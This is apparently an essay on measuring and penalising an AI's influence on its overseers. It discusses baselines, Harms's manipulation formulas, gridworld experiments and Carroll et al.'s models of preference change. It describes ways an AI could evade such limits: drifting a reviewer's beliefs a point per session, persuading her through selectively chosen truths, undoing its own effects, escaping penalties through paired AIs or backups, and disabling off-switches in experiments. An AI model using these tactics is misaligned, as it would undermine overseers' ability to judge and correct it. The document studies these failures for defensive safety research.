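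R = max over V of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|,

the largest gap that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination. For an overseer, the variables might be her belief about each code change and the standards she applies, but not what she had for lunch.

Choosing the variables takes judgement about what matters. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, so that over a billion years the planets end up in noticeably different orbits. Measured by the mass displaced, this effect is far larger than killing everyone on Earth. Likewise, if the reviewer's variables include a thousand facts about formatting and one about security, an AI could ruin her judgement of security while hardly changing the total.

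Another difficulty is whose probabilities to use. Armstrong and Levinstein use the AI's own, and note that an AI's ignorance helps: if it cannot predict how something will turn out, its two probabilities will be close together. Lindner and colleagues see this as a problem for more capable systems, because an AI that predicts in great detail will find that nearly everything it does has consequences. Suppose two AIs send the reviewer the same report, which calls a module "legacy code", and only one of them knows that she rejects anything described that way. That AI estimates that its influence is large, while the other estimates that it has almost none. This fits the idea that foreseeing an effect brings responsibility for it, but the reviewer rejects the change either way.

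### One point a session

The step-by-step baseline avoids much of this because it looks back only one action, so the compared worlds have had little time to diverge. It also penalizes each action only once, when it happens, and never penalizes inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) gives these reasons for still using it. Its AI compares the value of an action with the value of doing nothing from the same state, and receives a penalty if the action is worse.

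Some effects take time to appear. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of putting a vase on a conveyor belt. A comparison made immediately afterwards shows no damage, and by the time the vase falls off the end and breaks, the new baseline includes the broken vase too. They propose comparing everything that follows in two worlds, one where the AI acts now and then does nothing, and one where it does nothing from now on. With this change, a passing mention of a testing tool in a report would count as influence if it led the reviewer to adopt the tool months later.

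Running the worlds forward does not prevent drift. Suppose the company is considering whether to let changes into the product unread whenever the AI raises no flag, and the reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that this is a good idea. The company's rule allows the AI to shift her view by one point per session, compared with what it would have been if the AI had stayed silent in that session. If the AI makes her one point more favourable each time, she is at 70% after 40 sessions. The AI has never broken the rule, because each session starts from wherever the previous one left her. If she would have stayed at 30% without the AI, she has shifted 40 points from the no-AI baseline.

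Naiff and Goel discuss comparing over a window of several steps as a compromise. If the company allowed five points in any ten sessions, an AI that moved her by one point a session would break the rule in the sixth. An AI that moved her by half a point a session would follow the rule and still get her to 70% in 80 sessions. A longer window slows the drift further but brings back the problem of the worlds diverging.

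Drift isn't always bad. If the proposal is good, 40 sessions of honest evidence could produce the same rise in the reviewer's confidence. A steady rise would be suspicious if the AI could have produced it whether or not the proposal was good. A reviewer who knew that would learn nothing from the sessions and would stay at 30%, so a rise would show that she had misjudged the AI or that something other than evidence was moving her.

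The step-by-step baseline also treats a correction as new influence. Suppose the AI wrongly reports on Monday that a change is sound, which takes the reviewer from 70% to 91%. On Tuesday it tells her to disregard the report, and she returns to 70%. The step-by-step baseline counts 21 points of influence on each day, while under the no-AI baseline Tuesday's message removes Monday's influence. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a similar problem with agents in simulated rooms, which under the step-by-step baseline gain nothing by undoing their earlier actions, even when that would prevent damage.

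Small effects can add up across AIs as well as across sessions. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a plan to deflect an asteroid with a laser, in which two AIs each compute one of the two coordinates needed to aim it. Each AI measures its impact against worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever coordinate the AI supplies, so supplying the correct one has almost no impact. Both AIs therefore supply correct coordinates, and the laser hits. They propose this as a way to get useful work out of cautious systems, but it would also let two AIs influence a reviewer who approves a change only when both endorse it. If each AI measures its impact against worlds in which the other is off, neither endorsement affects her decision, although together they determine it.

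### The original overseer or the current one

Choosing between the starting-state and step-by-step baselines involves deciding which version of the user has authority over the AI. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI alignment, asked Christiano in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* whether a corrigible AI should answer to the user as he was at the start or as he is now.

Christiano had argued that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible AI tends to become more so. He said he would ask his AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answered that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he did not endorse, and it would adjust. An AI that wanted to get around this would have to lie, and keep lying as he asked more questions. Armstrong thought this relied too much on the AI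 successfully informing people, since truthful answers can mislead. For example, the billionaire's valet could say that he was trying to help his employer write the will to the best of his abilities.

Dai's example involves no deceit. The AI openly says that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, the user probably ought to value something he doesn't, and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. But its understanding is skewed, so it overrates some kinds of argument, and its effort to explain clearly makes them very convincing. The user can question it at length, get only honest answers and still end up with the wrong value.

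Dai argued that if the AI answers to the original user, nothing corrects it after such a mistake, because the only person left to do so is the current user, who now agrees with it. If it answers to the current user, corrections still work, but the AI can change the standard it is corrected against.

Christiano chose the current user without hesitation, since he thought only this choice gives a basin of attraction. He accepted that the user's values would change, and wanted the AI to change them in the way the user wants, so that people would be no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He also thought it plausible that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religion had already caused more change in people's values that they never endorsed than AI will. Dai worried that small errors about how a user wants to change could grow into large ones. He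 also expected many users to have only a vague idea of how they want to change, so the AI's own tendencies would determine the rest. Christiano agreed that these were real problems but thought them less urgent than getting corrigibility right.

Answering to the original overseer would mean that the AI kept applying the reviewer's standards from the first day, even after she had learned that some of them were wrong. She would hardly be overseeing it if her new instructions did not count. Answering to the current overseer means that if someone asks after 40 sessions whether she objects to the AI's influence, the person who replies is the one at 70%. I think Christiano's choice is the better rule for whose instructions to follow, but the original overseer's standards can still serve as evidence. The company could keep a dated record of them and show it to the reviewer from time to time, so that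 she can judge whether she has learned something or merely got used to the AI.

### Which quantity to compare

After choosing a baseline, a company still has to decide what to compare in the two situations. Carroll and colleagues' cognitive state includes both beliefs and wants, but they think it would be strange to say someone wants something new when only her beliefs about the world have changed. A company that shared this view might leave the reviewer's beliefs out of the comparison and track only her standards. An AI could then mislead her about every change without counting as an influence on her.

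If her beliefs do belong in the comparison, their average is the wrong number to track, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow show in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible can choose which test to run, but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the test works.

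The prosecutor chooses a test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it incriminates therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. Her average estimate of the chance of guilt is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before the test.

No test could get the prosecutor more convictions. The judge's average belief in guilt has to stay at 30%, and she convicts only when her belief is at least 50%, so she can convict at most 30/50, or 60%, of the defendants. Without any test she would have convicted nobody. A rule that forbade the prosecutor to change the judge's average belief would not constrain him. It would only constrain an adviser whose reliability she had misjudged, as with drift.

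One might instead limit the size of each shift in belief. With the prosecutor's test, the judge moves up 20 points for 60 defendants and down 30 points for 40, an average shift of 24 points. With a perfect test, she would move up 70 points for the 30 guilty and down 30 points for the 70 innocent, an average of 42. A limit of 30 points would allow the prosecutor's test and forbid the perfect one. Yet the judge reaches 30 wrong verdicts in 100 with the prosecutor's test, as many as if she acquitted everyone, and none with the perfect test.

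Counting changed decisions works better in the courtroom, where the prosecutor's test changes 60 verdicts and the perfect test changes only 30. It fails for the reviewer. The careful AI alters 69 of her decisions and lets 6 faulty changes through, while an AI that flagged every faulty change and no sound ones would alter 70 and let none through. A limit of 69 altered decisions would therefore permit the careful AI and rule out the flawless one.

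## What happens when an AI is penalised for changing its overseers

Instead of limiting influence, a company can put a price on it. The AI earns a score for its task and loses points for any difference it makes to the reviewer, measured against the chosen baseline:

total = task score − β × departure from the baseline.

The number β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues, who use this design for side effects in general, explain β with two examples. An AI crossing a room saves only a moment by walking into a vase, so a small penalty is enough to make it go around. But an AI can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

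The size of the penalty, β, matters a lot to the reviewer. Her 80% threshold for approval fits someone who thinks one approved fault cancels out four approved sound changes. By that standard, the careful AI scores 63 − 4 × 6 = 39 points per 100 changes, and a flawless AI scores 70. Suppose the company deducts β points for every decision the AI alters. The careful AI's total is then 39 − 69β and the flawless AI's is 70 − 70β, while an AI that never writes anything gets 0. At β = 0.5, both do better by reporting. At β = 0.6, the careful AI's total is −2.4, so it would do better to write nothing, and the flawless AI would too if β were above 1.

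The company could address that difficulty by looking for a β that works, but there is another. Training pushes an AI towards the highest total it can get, and the AI can raise the total by shrinking the measured departure while keeping its task score. Some ways of doing this are worse than the influence that worried the designers.

### Harms's formulas

In 2024 Max Harms worked out his stopgap rule against changing a human's values as a pair of formulas. They compare an AI's policy π with the null policy π₀. P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the values the overseer might come to hold if the AI follows π. A function called sim measures how similar two such distributions are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they do not overlap. One function Harms suggests is

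sim = exp(−KL), where KL = Σ P(v | π) × ln[P(v | π) / P(v | π₀)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two match.

The formulas also need a measure of the overseer's power. Harms defines a person's power as how much better things go, by her own values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on randomly chosen ones. His example is a queen ordering dinner. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. If she acted on random values, it would be worth 13.3, so her power is about 31. Perfectly obedient servants would raise it to about 57. Servants who read her wishes in her face and ignore her orders would bring her pizza every night, but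 her power would be zero, because her orders would make no difference.

Empowerment is the amount by which a policy raises the overseer's expected power compared with the null policy. Harms then defines

manipulation(π) = [1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))] / sim − 1

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim.

In the formula for manipulation, the max term is zero unless the AI leaves the overseer with less power than she would have had under the null policy. Dividing by sim raises the score as her values move away from what they would have been. Subtracting 1 gives a score of zero to an AI that changes neither her power nor her values. The AI aims to maximise corrigibility, so it gains by giving her power and loses part of that gain if her values shift. Harms multiplied the two terms because he could not say how much value change is equivalent to a unit of power.

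Suppose that under the null policy the reviewer has a 20% chance of coming to favour stricter testing, and that an honest lesson from the AI about past failures would raise this to 50%. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) ≈ 0.223,

and sim is exp(−0.223) = 0.8. If she loses no power, the lesson's manipulation score is 1 / 0.8 − 1 = 0.25.

Now suppose the AI uses covert conditioning instead. It makes her screen respond a little faster whenever she chooses the stricter tests, and this also gives her a 50% chance of coming to favour them. The numbers in the formula stay the same, so the score is 0.25 again. The formula uses only the values she ends up with, not how she came to hold them. The power term does not distinguish the two cases either. Harms averages power over every set of values a person might hold, weighted by a fixed distribution, so replacing her actual values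 with others need not lower the average.

The corrigibility formula also makes the AI prefer not to teach. If a lesson gives the reviewer 10 units of power but changes her values, it scores 10 × 0.8 = 8, while a plan that gives her 9 units and leaves her values unchanged scores 9.

Harms published the formulas with a warning that they were certainly wrong, and he listed several of the failures below himself. In 2025 he reported a worse one in the definition of power. The formulas define power as a difference, and an AI can enlarge it by reducing the quantity subtracted, which is how well things go for people who act on random values. An AI could do this by making the world terrible whenever people's actions match their values, and obeying them only when they don't match. Real people mostly act on their values, so in practice the AI would wreck the world. Harms now recommends discarding the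 formulas except as a cautionary tale. The other failures come from comparing the overseer's values with those she would have had under a null policy, so a better definition of power would not remove them.

### Teaching, protecting and undoing

The simplest failure is that the AI is penalised for honest teaching. Arbital's *Low impact* shows why it is hard to exempt the effects that designers want. If designers ask an AI to paint all cars pink, they expect people to notice, and they do not want the AI to interfere with anyone's eyesight to keep its impact small. They might therefore exempt everything that follows from the cars being pink. But the AI could then use paint made of self-replicating machines, and whatever the machines did afterwards would be exempt too. To allow people to notice the paint without also allowing the machines to consume people, the designers would have to specify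 which consequences are acceptable, which a general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

Likewise, if the company exempts every change in the reviewer that follows from reading a true report, it exempts honest teaching, but also any change the AI can cause by choosing which true reports she reads. Under this exemption, the valet who taught the billionaire about charities would not be penalised.

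The company could instead keep a list of approved effects. Arbital points out that an AI that plans across several tasks might then try to influence what the programmers put on the list, or steer them towards tasks with smaller effects. A penalty on influence would thus give the AI a new reason to influence people. Arbital also suggests a more modest use, in which the measure only sorts a plan's effects by size so that operators can ask about the large ones. For example, a company could have a second person look at any report that the AI expects to change the reviewer's views a great deal, leaving people to judge whether the influence is good.

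Wei Dai raised a different objection in reply to Harms. An AI that has to keep its overseer's values close to what they would have been without its help cannot defend her against anyone else who is trying to change them. Suppose a vendor's salesman is trying to get the reviewer to favour looser testing, and under the null policy there is a 60% chance that she will come to favour it. The AI could cut this to 20% by warning her about his methods, but similarity would then be about 0.72 and the manipulation score about 0.40. That is a higher manipulation score than the covert conditioning received, whereas the AI would score zero if it let the salesman carry on.

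Harms agreed, and thought the problem went further. The AI could not even give its overseer general tools that she might use to protect herself, and in the extreme case it might influence her on the salesman's behalf. He proposed making the comparison over a much shorter period. He imagined that the AI has a tiny chance, say one in 10³⁰, of freezing for any given minute, and compared the overseer's values with what they would be if it froze. Since values hardly change in a minute, this amounts to comparing her with how she is when the AI is not acting on her at that moment. The AI could then build her a fortress if she asked for one, even though her values would end up far from where they would have been had it always done nothing.

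This answers Dai's objection, but it brings back the problem of drift, which Harms's measure barely penalises because the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift. If the AI moved the reviewer's chance of favouring stricter testing from 20% to 50%, one percentage point at a time in thirty separate minutes, the manipulation scores would add up to only about 0.007, compared with 0.25 for the same change made all at once. Harms did suggest also giving some weight to earlier and later versions of the overseer, but he did not work out how.

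If the AI is still compared with one that always does nothing, it also gains by reversing its own effects. Once it has collected any reward from the reviewer's lesson, it can talk her out of what she learned. Her chance of favouring stricter testing then falls back to 20%, and similarity returns to 1. Harms saw that his formula might reward this. In one of Yudkowsky's grimmer examples on Arbital, an AI that cures cancer might keep the world's death rate unchanged by killing people in other ways. In another, an AI might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action. Arbital uses the term "stasis incentives" for this second kind of motive, because the AI tries to keep the world as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

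Even a perfect prediction of that history may include unwanted changes to the overseers. If an AI really did nothing, its owners would switch it off and build another, just as Armstrong and Levinstein expected people to try again when the signal failed. Harms noticed that if the replacement would have gradually changed the overseers' values, the real AI comes closest to its baseline by changing them in the same way. In the reviewer's company, the replacement might be the lax version of the AI, which would give a penalised AI a reason to make the reviewer as lenient as the lax version would have.

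Arbital describes a related loophole, which it credits to Armstrong. If two AIs have the same job and each would take over if the other stopped, each can reason that its own impact is close to zero, because the other would have done almost exactly the same thing. Two AIs that would each have persuaded the reviewer of the same conclusion would both escape the penalty. A single AI might even build a backup of itself during one task so that its measured impact in the next is small.

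### Sushi, vases and off-switches

Researchers have tested some of these predictions, but mostly on objects rather than people. Their experiments use gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, in which an agent learns by trial and error to reach a goal.

In 2018 Alexander Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, described a dilemma that had nearly made him give up on measuring impact. If an agent is penalised for all effects in the world, it gains by stopping other agents from causing any. If it can tell which effects other agents cause and is not penalised for those, it gains by getting those agents to do its work. For example, if the reviewer's AI is penalised for changes to the product but not for her decisions, it receives a smaller penalty for persuading her to make a change than for making the change itself.

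Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference, where an agent blocks changes that others cause, in a simulated conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. To test for offsetting, where an agent undoes an effect it has already been rewarded for, they put a vase on a belt that will carry it off the end and break it. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

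The researchers combined each baseline with several measures of distance. Relative reachability is the average reduction, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. Attainable utility is the average change in how well the agent could achieve each of a set of possible goals. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, averaged the results over 20 runs, and chose the best of eight values of β for every penalty and world, so a badly chosen β probably does not explain the failures.

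| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away from the customer | Saves the vase |
| No AI (always the null action) | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, collects the reward, then usually puts it back to break |
| Step by step | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase |

In tests of relative reachability and attainable utility, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where 1 is ideal behaviour. The agents that interfered or offset scored 0, so the penalties had created the bad behaviour. The one clear exception to offsetting was an agent penalised only for losing access to states, however many steps it would take to reach them. It kept the vase safe. Since it could always put the vase back on the belt, it received no penalty for taking it off and so had nothing to offset.

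Penalising only losses, as a way to fix the teaching problem, caused trouble in another of the researchers' tests, in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. With the no-AI baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch. Agents penalised for gains as well left it alone, because staying on when they would otherwise have been off counted as a gain. The researchers warn that penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

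Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, worked out the attainable-utility penalty. For an action *a* in state *s* it is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, null action)|,

where Qᵢ is the reward the agent could go on to collect if it pursued goal *i* after that action. They divide this by a scaling term and multiply it by a weight λ, which does the job of β. They used the step-by-step baseline because an agent paid for rescuing a vase could otherwise throw it away afterwards. The goals in the sum need not include the one the designers really want. The experiments used 30 randomly generated goals by default, and five turned out to be enough to discourage side effects.

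Two of their findings are relevant to overseers. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and put every other goal out of reach. Similarly, an AI might write nothing because writing would incur a larger penalty. Their simplest agent, which learned without a model of the world, also failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step and then acting freely. After one idle step it could still disable the switch, so disabling it now seemed to make little difference. With the settings they used, the penalty was 1 when it should have been 250. Likewise, an AI that could win the reviewer over tomorrow would hardly count winning her over today as a change. The remedy, as with other delayed effects, is to run the comparison further ahead, which requires a model of what would happen.

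None of these worlds contains anyone whose mind can change. The sushi customer eats whatever arrives, and in one of Turner's worlds the human paces back and forth. Attainable utility also measures what the agent can do, as a stand-in for what people can do. It would probably register an AI gaining the reviewer's trust, since trust helps with almost any goal, but it could fail to register a change in what she wants if that change left the AI no more capable.

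Carroll and three co-authors came closer to the real problem in 2022, when they simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes shift with what it shows them. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone used it. They then penalised the recommender for causing shifts outside a range they treated as safe, such as the changes users would have undergone without its interference. In the simulation, recommenders with this penalty avoided steering users towards easily satisfied tastes and still produced engagement.

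This suggests that a penalty on changing people can work when designers can predict the changes and agree on which are natural. However, the users were simulated, and their preferences changed according to rules the researchers had written. A recommender can also keep users engaged reasonably well without teaching them anything, whereas an AI whose job is to inform its overseer has to teach the overseer something.

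### Proposals since 2025

A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to prevent this by ranking five objectives and weighting them so that task reward cannot make up for breaching the safety objectives. From highest to lowest priority, the AI should wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, say only true things, have a low impact and do its task. He proves that in a one-round game, an AI that follows these objectives perfectly will always wait for approval and never lie, and that small errors in learning the objectives lead to a correspondingly small chance of failure.

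His low-impact term adapts Turner's penalty to an AI that is unsure what state the world is in. It takes a set of quantities between 0 and 1, such as whether the off-switch works, and averages how far the AI's expectation of each one moves:

(1/k) × Σ |expected uᵢ now − expected uᵢ after the action|.

The penalty measures change from the present because Nayebi defines the imagined null action as one that leaves the world exactly as it is. This is a starting-state baseline that resets at every step. It does no harm in his one-round game, where only the AI and the human act. In an office, the AI would be penalised whenever a colleague changed the reviewer's mind, as under any starting-state baseline. It would then have the same reason to interfere as the agent in the sushi restaurant, though it would have to get approval first. Offsetting is less of a problem, because the AI would be penalised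 again for undoing a change.

Whether the penalty covers changes to the overseer's mind depends on which quantities the designers choose. If one of them is the probability that the reviewer favours stricter testing, the honest lesson and the covert conditioning both raise it from 20% to 50% and receive the same penalty. If none of them concerns her views, neither is penalised.

The truthfulness objective distinguishes a true lesson from a lie by giving the AI +1 if every sentence it utters is true and −1 otherwise. An AI that says nothing also gets +1, as does one that selects true sentences to steer its overseer. Nayebi's proof that the AI benefits people on balance also assumes a vigilant overseer, who switches the AI off whenever she should expect its action to do worse than shutdown, given what she has seen and what the AI has told her. She therefore has to know what the AI's messages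 and silences imply, like the reviewer who knows how often her AI flags sound changes and how often it flags faulty ones.

For longer interactions, Nayebi adds a meter of lost control that runs from 0 to 1, and forbids any move that would raise it more than the null action would. This addresses drift directly, but his bound on the chance that the meter ever passes a level *x* in T rounds, exp(−x² / 2T), is weak. Over 40 rounds, it guarantees only that the chance of passing 0.9 is at most about 99%. He acknowledges some practical gaps, writing that the available signals for honesty and impact work at the length of a chat but need further development for agents that run for hours.

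*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty like Turner's to language-model agents. Several evaluators score each proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as deferring, and the agent loses points for every difference between the two sets of scores. The penalty's weight, β, rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, so nobody has to guess it in advance. Like other step-by-step comparisons, this should give the agent little reason to undo its work later. It would penalise influence on the overseer only if one of the evaluators checked for it.

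*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method that uses no such penalty. The AI pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent changes to its goals without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. The method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds and with prompted language models. It addresses resistance to correction, which is narrower than influence on what overseers believe or want.

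*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes removing the task score and training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, with the single goal of empowering designated people to understand, correct and control them. If told to maximise profits, such a model would ask about timescales and limits, and make sure its user could still change or stop the work. Without a separate task to complete, the model has no competing reason to win its overseers over. But helping people understand it changes what they believe, so it still needs some way to tell good changes from bad.

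In one surprising training example from the paper, the overseer orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history to educate him. The paper classes this as a failure of corrigibility because the AI is pursuing a goal other than his power to correct it. By this standard, whether teaching is penalised depends on the goal it serves. This avoids penalising all teaching and requires no baseline, but it does require knowing the AI's goal.

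One of the plan's training methods could still bring back a baseline. It rewards models according to a formal measure of corrigibility, for which the plan cites Harms's 2024 work. Since Harms has withdrawn his formula, this method has no measure to use until someone finds a better one. Even in 2024, he preferred training on carefully chosen examples. The paper is a research agenda without results, and progress may be slow. According to Wilbin, who interviewed him, Harms thinks that effectively nobody works full-time on corrigibility and that the field needs experiments.

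Dai doubted that examples would settle what counts as manipulating someone's values. The people who write them may disagree about it, and the AI might then generalise in ways nobody intended. Harms replied that he would start with a narrow set of familiar tasks and uncontroversial cases, try to list every form manipulation could take there, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. Experiments could then gradually relax the passivity. This seems sensible for an AI that acts in the world. But when the reviewer's AI is passive, its report is empty, and she will take that as a sign that the change is probably sound unless she knows the AI is working outside its familiar tasks.

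## Judging influence by what overseers would prefer

A penalty on influence counts every change in the reviewer against the AI. A designer could instead let the AI influence the reviewer and ask whether she would want the result. The baseline, such as a year of reviewing without the AI, is then the outcome that the AI has to improve on, judged by the reviewer's own preferences.

This approach can separate the honest lesson from the covert conditioning, which Harms's formulas gave the same score. The reviewer can rate the lesson highly and the conditioning poorly, whatever effect they have on her views on testing. But the AI may have changed the preferences she uses to judge them, which is also a problem for an AI that answers to the current overseer.

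### A different score from each self

Carroll and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the AI takes an action in some state of the world, and the world moves to a new state with a certain probability. A fixed reward function assigns a number to each step, and the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

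Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person. At each step she has a cognitive state θ, and the AI's action can change θ as well as the world, with probability

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action).

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. A man with ordinary views can therefore score the actions an AI might take if he became a conspiracy theorist, and as a conspiracy theorist he could score the actions it might take while he holds ordinary views. Carroll and colleagues call these versions of a person his selves.

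If one policy is best by every self's scores, the designers can choose it. Otherwise, the case is "normatively ambiguous", and the designers have to decide whose scores to add up.

### Bob's preferences at each moment

The main example is Bob, who believes conspiracy theories only as long as the AI keeps showing them to him. When he holds ordinary views, he gives 10 points to a step where the AI does nothing and −100 to a step where it shows him theories. When he believes the theories, he gives −100 to a step where the AI does nothing and 100 to a step where it shows him more.

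One natural objective is to score each step by Bob's preferences at the start of that step, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. The first theory the AI shows Bob scores −100 because he is not yet a believer, and each later one scores 100 because he has become one.

| Steps the AI plans for | Total if it always shows theories | Total if it always does nothing |
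|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When its plan covers three or more steps, the AI does best by turning Bob into a believer and keeping him one. This result does not depend on the example's particular numbers. For simple cases in which preference changes are permanent, Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI with a long enough plan will always influence the person if it could keep the changed person more satisfied on average. They think recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement come close to this objective, because such systems count each click as the user makes it.

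A defender of the real-time reward could say that the AI is right because, if the numbers are accurate, Bob spends one step in distress and nine in delight. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes both that satisfaction at different times can be added and that 100 points from the believer are worth as much as 100 from ordinary Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

The scores are also open to tactical voting. Over ten steps, ordinary Bob could block his conversion by scoring the first theory at −801, which brings the total for influence down to 99, just below the 100 for doing nothing. The believer could then raise his own scores from 100 to 200 so that conversion wins again by a wide margin, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

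Another of their examples counts against the real-time reward even more clearly. The AI can put a person in a state where she scores everything 20 points higher. In her usual state, she gives 5 points to the AI doing nothing and 0 to its influence, and in the altered state she gives 25 and 20. In both states she would rather the AI did nothing. But over ten steps, influencing her nine times and then stopping earns 185 points, while leaving her alone earns 50. Carroll and colleagues would respect her judgement, since it is the same in both states, rather than have the AI make her happier against her wishes.

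### Lock-in, and a poet who hates poetry

Designers could avoid rewarding the AI for Bob's conversion by using only the preferences he had at the start. An AI that begins with ordinary Bob would then leave him alone. But if the designers first ask Bob for his preferences when he is already a believer, the AI will show him theories at every step. If he recovers his ordinary views, it will turn him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month might not help, because the AI will have kept him a believer who asks for more theories.

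If a therapy chatbot's designers record a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Lock-in can also stop people from trying things. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whatever task he does. If he starts out caring only about serving plates, a robot that maximises his initial preferences has a reason to keep him from handling onions, because he might come to enjoy it.

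This is the drawback of answering to the original overseer, the option Christiano rejected in his exchange with Dai. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives another reason to expect problems with preferences recorded only once. It argues that an AI's own operation creates situations its designers did not foresee, and that these situations change what words such as "honesty" and "safety" mean. On this view, collecting new preference data does not solve the problem, because people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too pessimistic as a general claim, since people revise their concepts when their circumstances change, but they may do so more slowly than the AI changes those circumstances.

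Even if an AI judges its influence by a person's fixed initial preferences, it can have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, wants to become a poet but does nothing about it. He knows that being a poet might not make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one.

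An AI that maximises Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it, even though he then scores each step of that life at −10. The AI has no incentive to change what he wants, and the change is a side effect of giving him what he used to want. However low his later scores were, even −1,000 per step, the AI would make the same choice, because that choice depends only on his initial preferences.

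### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two already described. They introduce the constrained and all-selves objectives and find rough counterparts of the others in earlier work.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | Why someone might choose it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | She is the one living through that step | It rewards making her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
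| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | She judges only after the AI has finished influencing her |
| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Later changes in her preferences do not enter the score | It causes lock-in, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would probably have had at each step without the AI | It allows her to develop | It ignores anything she learns from the AI, and still pushes Derek |
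| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each step, but only policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged are allowed | It rules out influence | It often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By her current preferences, one step ahead | An AI that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | It works if they are right | They have to know which set is correct, and the AI may still push her away from it |
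| All-selves rule (ParetoUD) | Every self she could become must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | No self is worse off because the AI exists | One dissenting self can forbid an action |

Bob fares worst under the final reward. Even if the AI acts only once, showing him theories turns him into a believer, who then judges the action and gives it 100 points, while doing nothing earns 10 from ordinary Bob. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, though they stress that such comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

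An objective that works for one example often fails on another. An AI that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because he would be unhappy as a poet, but it converts Bob. Under the initial, natural shifts and myopic objectives, the AI leaves Bob alone if he starts with ordinary views, but it pushes Derek into poetry. The AI leaves both men alone, without requiring the designers to pick the right self by hand, only under the constrained objective and the all-selves rule.

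### Keeping to the course without the AI

The natural shifts reward combines a baseline with a person's preferences. At each step, it averages the scores of all her possible selves, weighted by how likely each would be at that time if the AI had always done nothing:

score of a step = Σ P(θ at that time | null policy) × R_θ(step).

The reviewer had a 20% chance of coming to favour stricter testing without the AI's influence. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to run a slow security test on each change. She would score the test at 6 if she favoured strict testing and at −2 if she didn't. The AI's score for running it is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.4, so it skips the test. The AI cannot improve this score by changing her mind, which removes the incentive that ruined the real-time reward.

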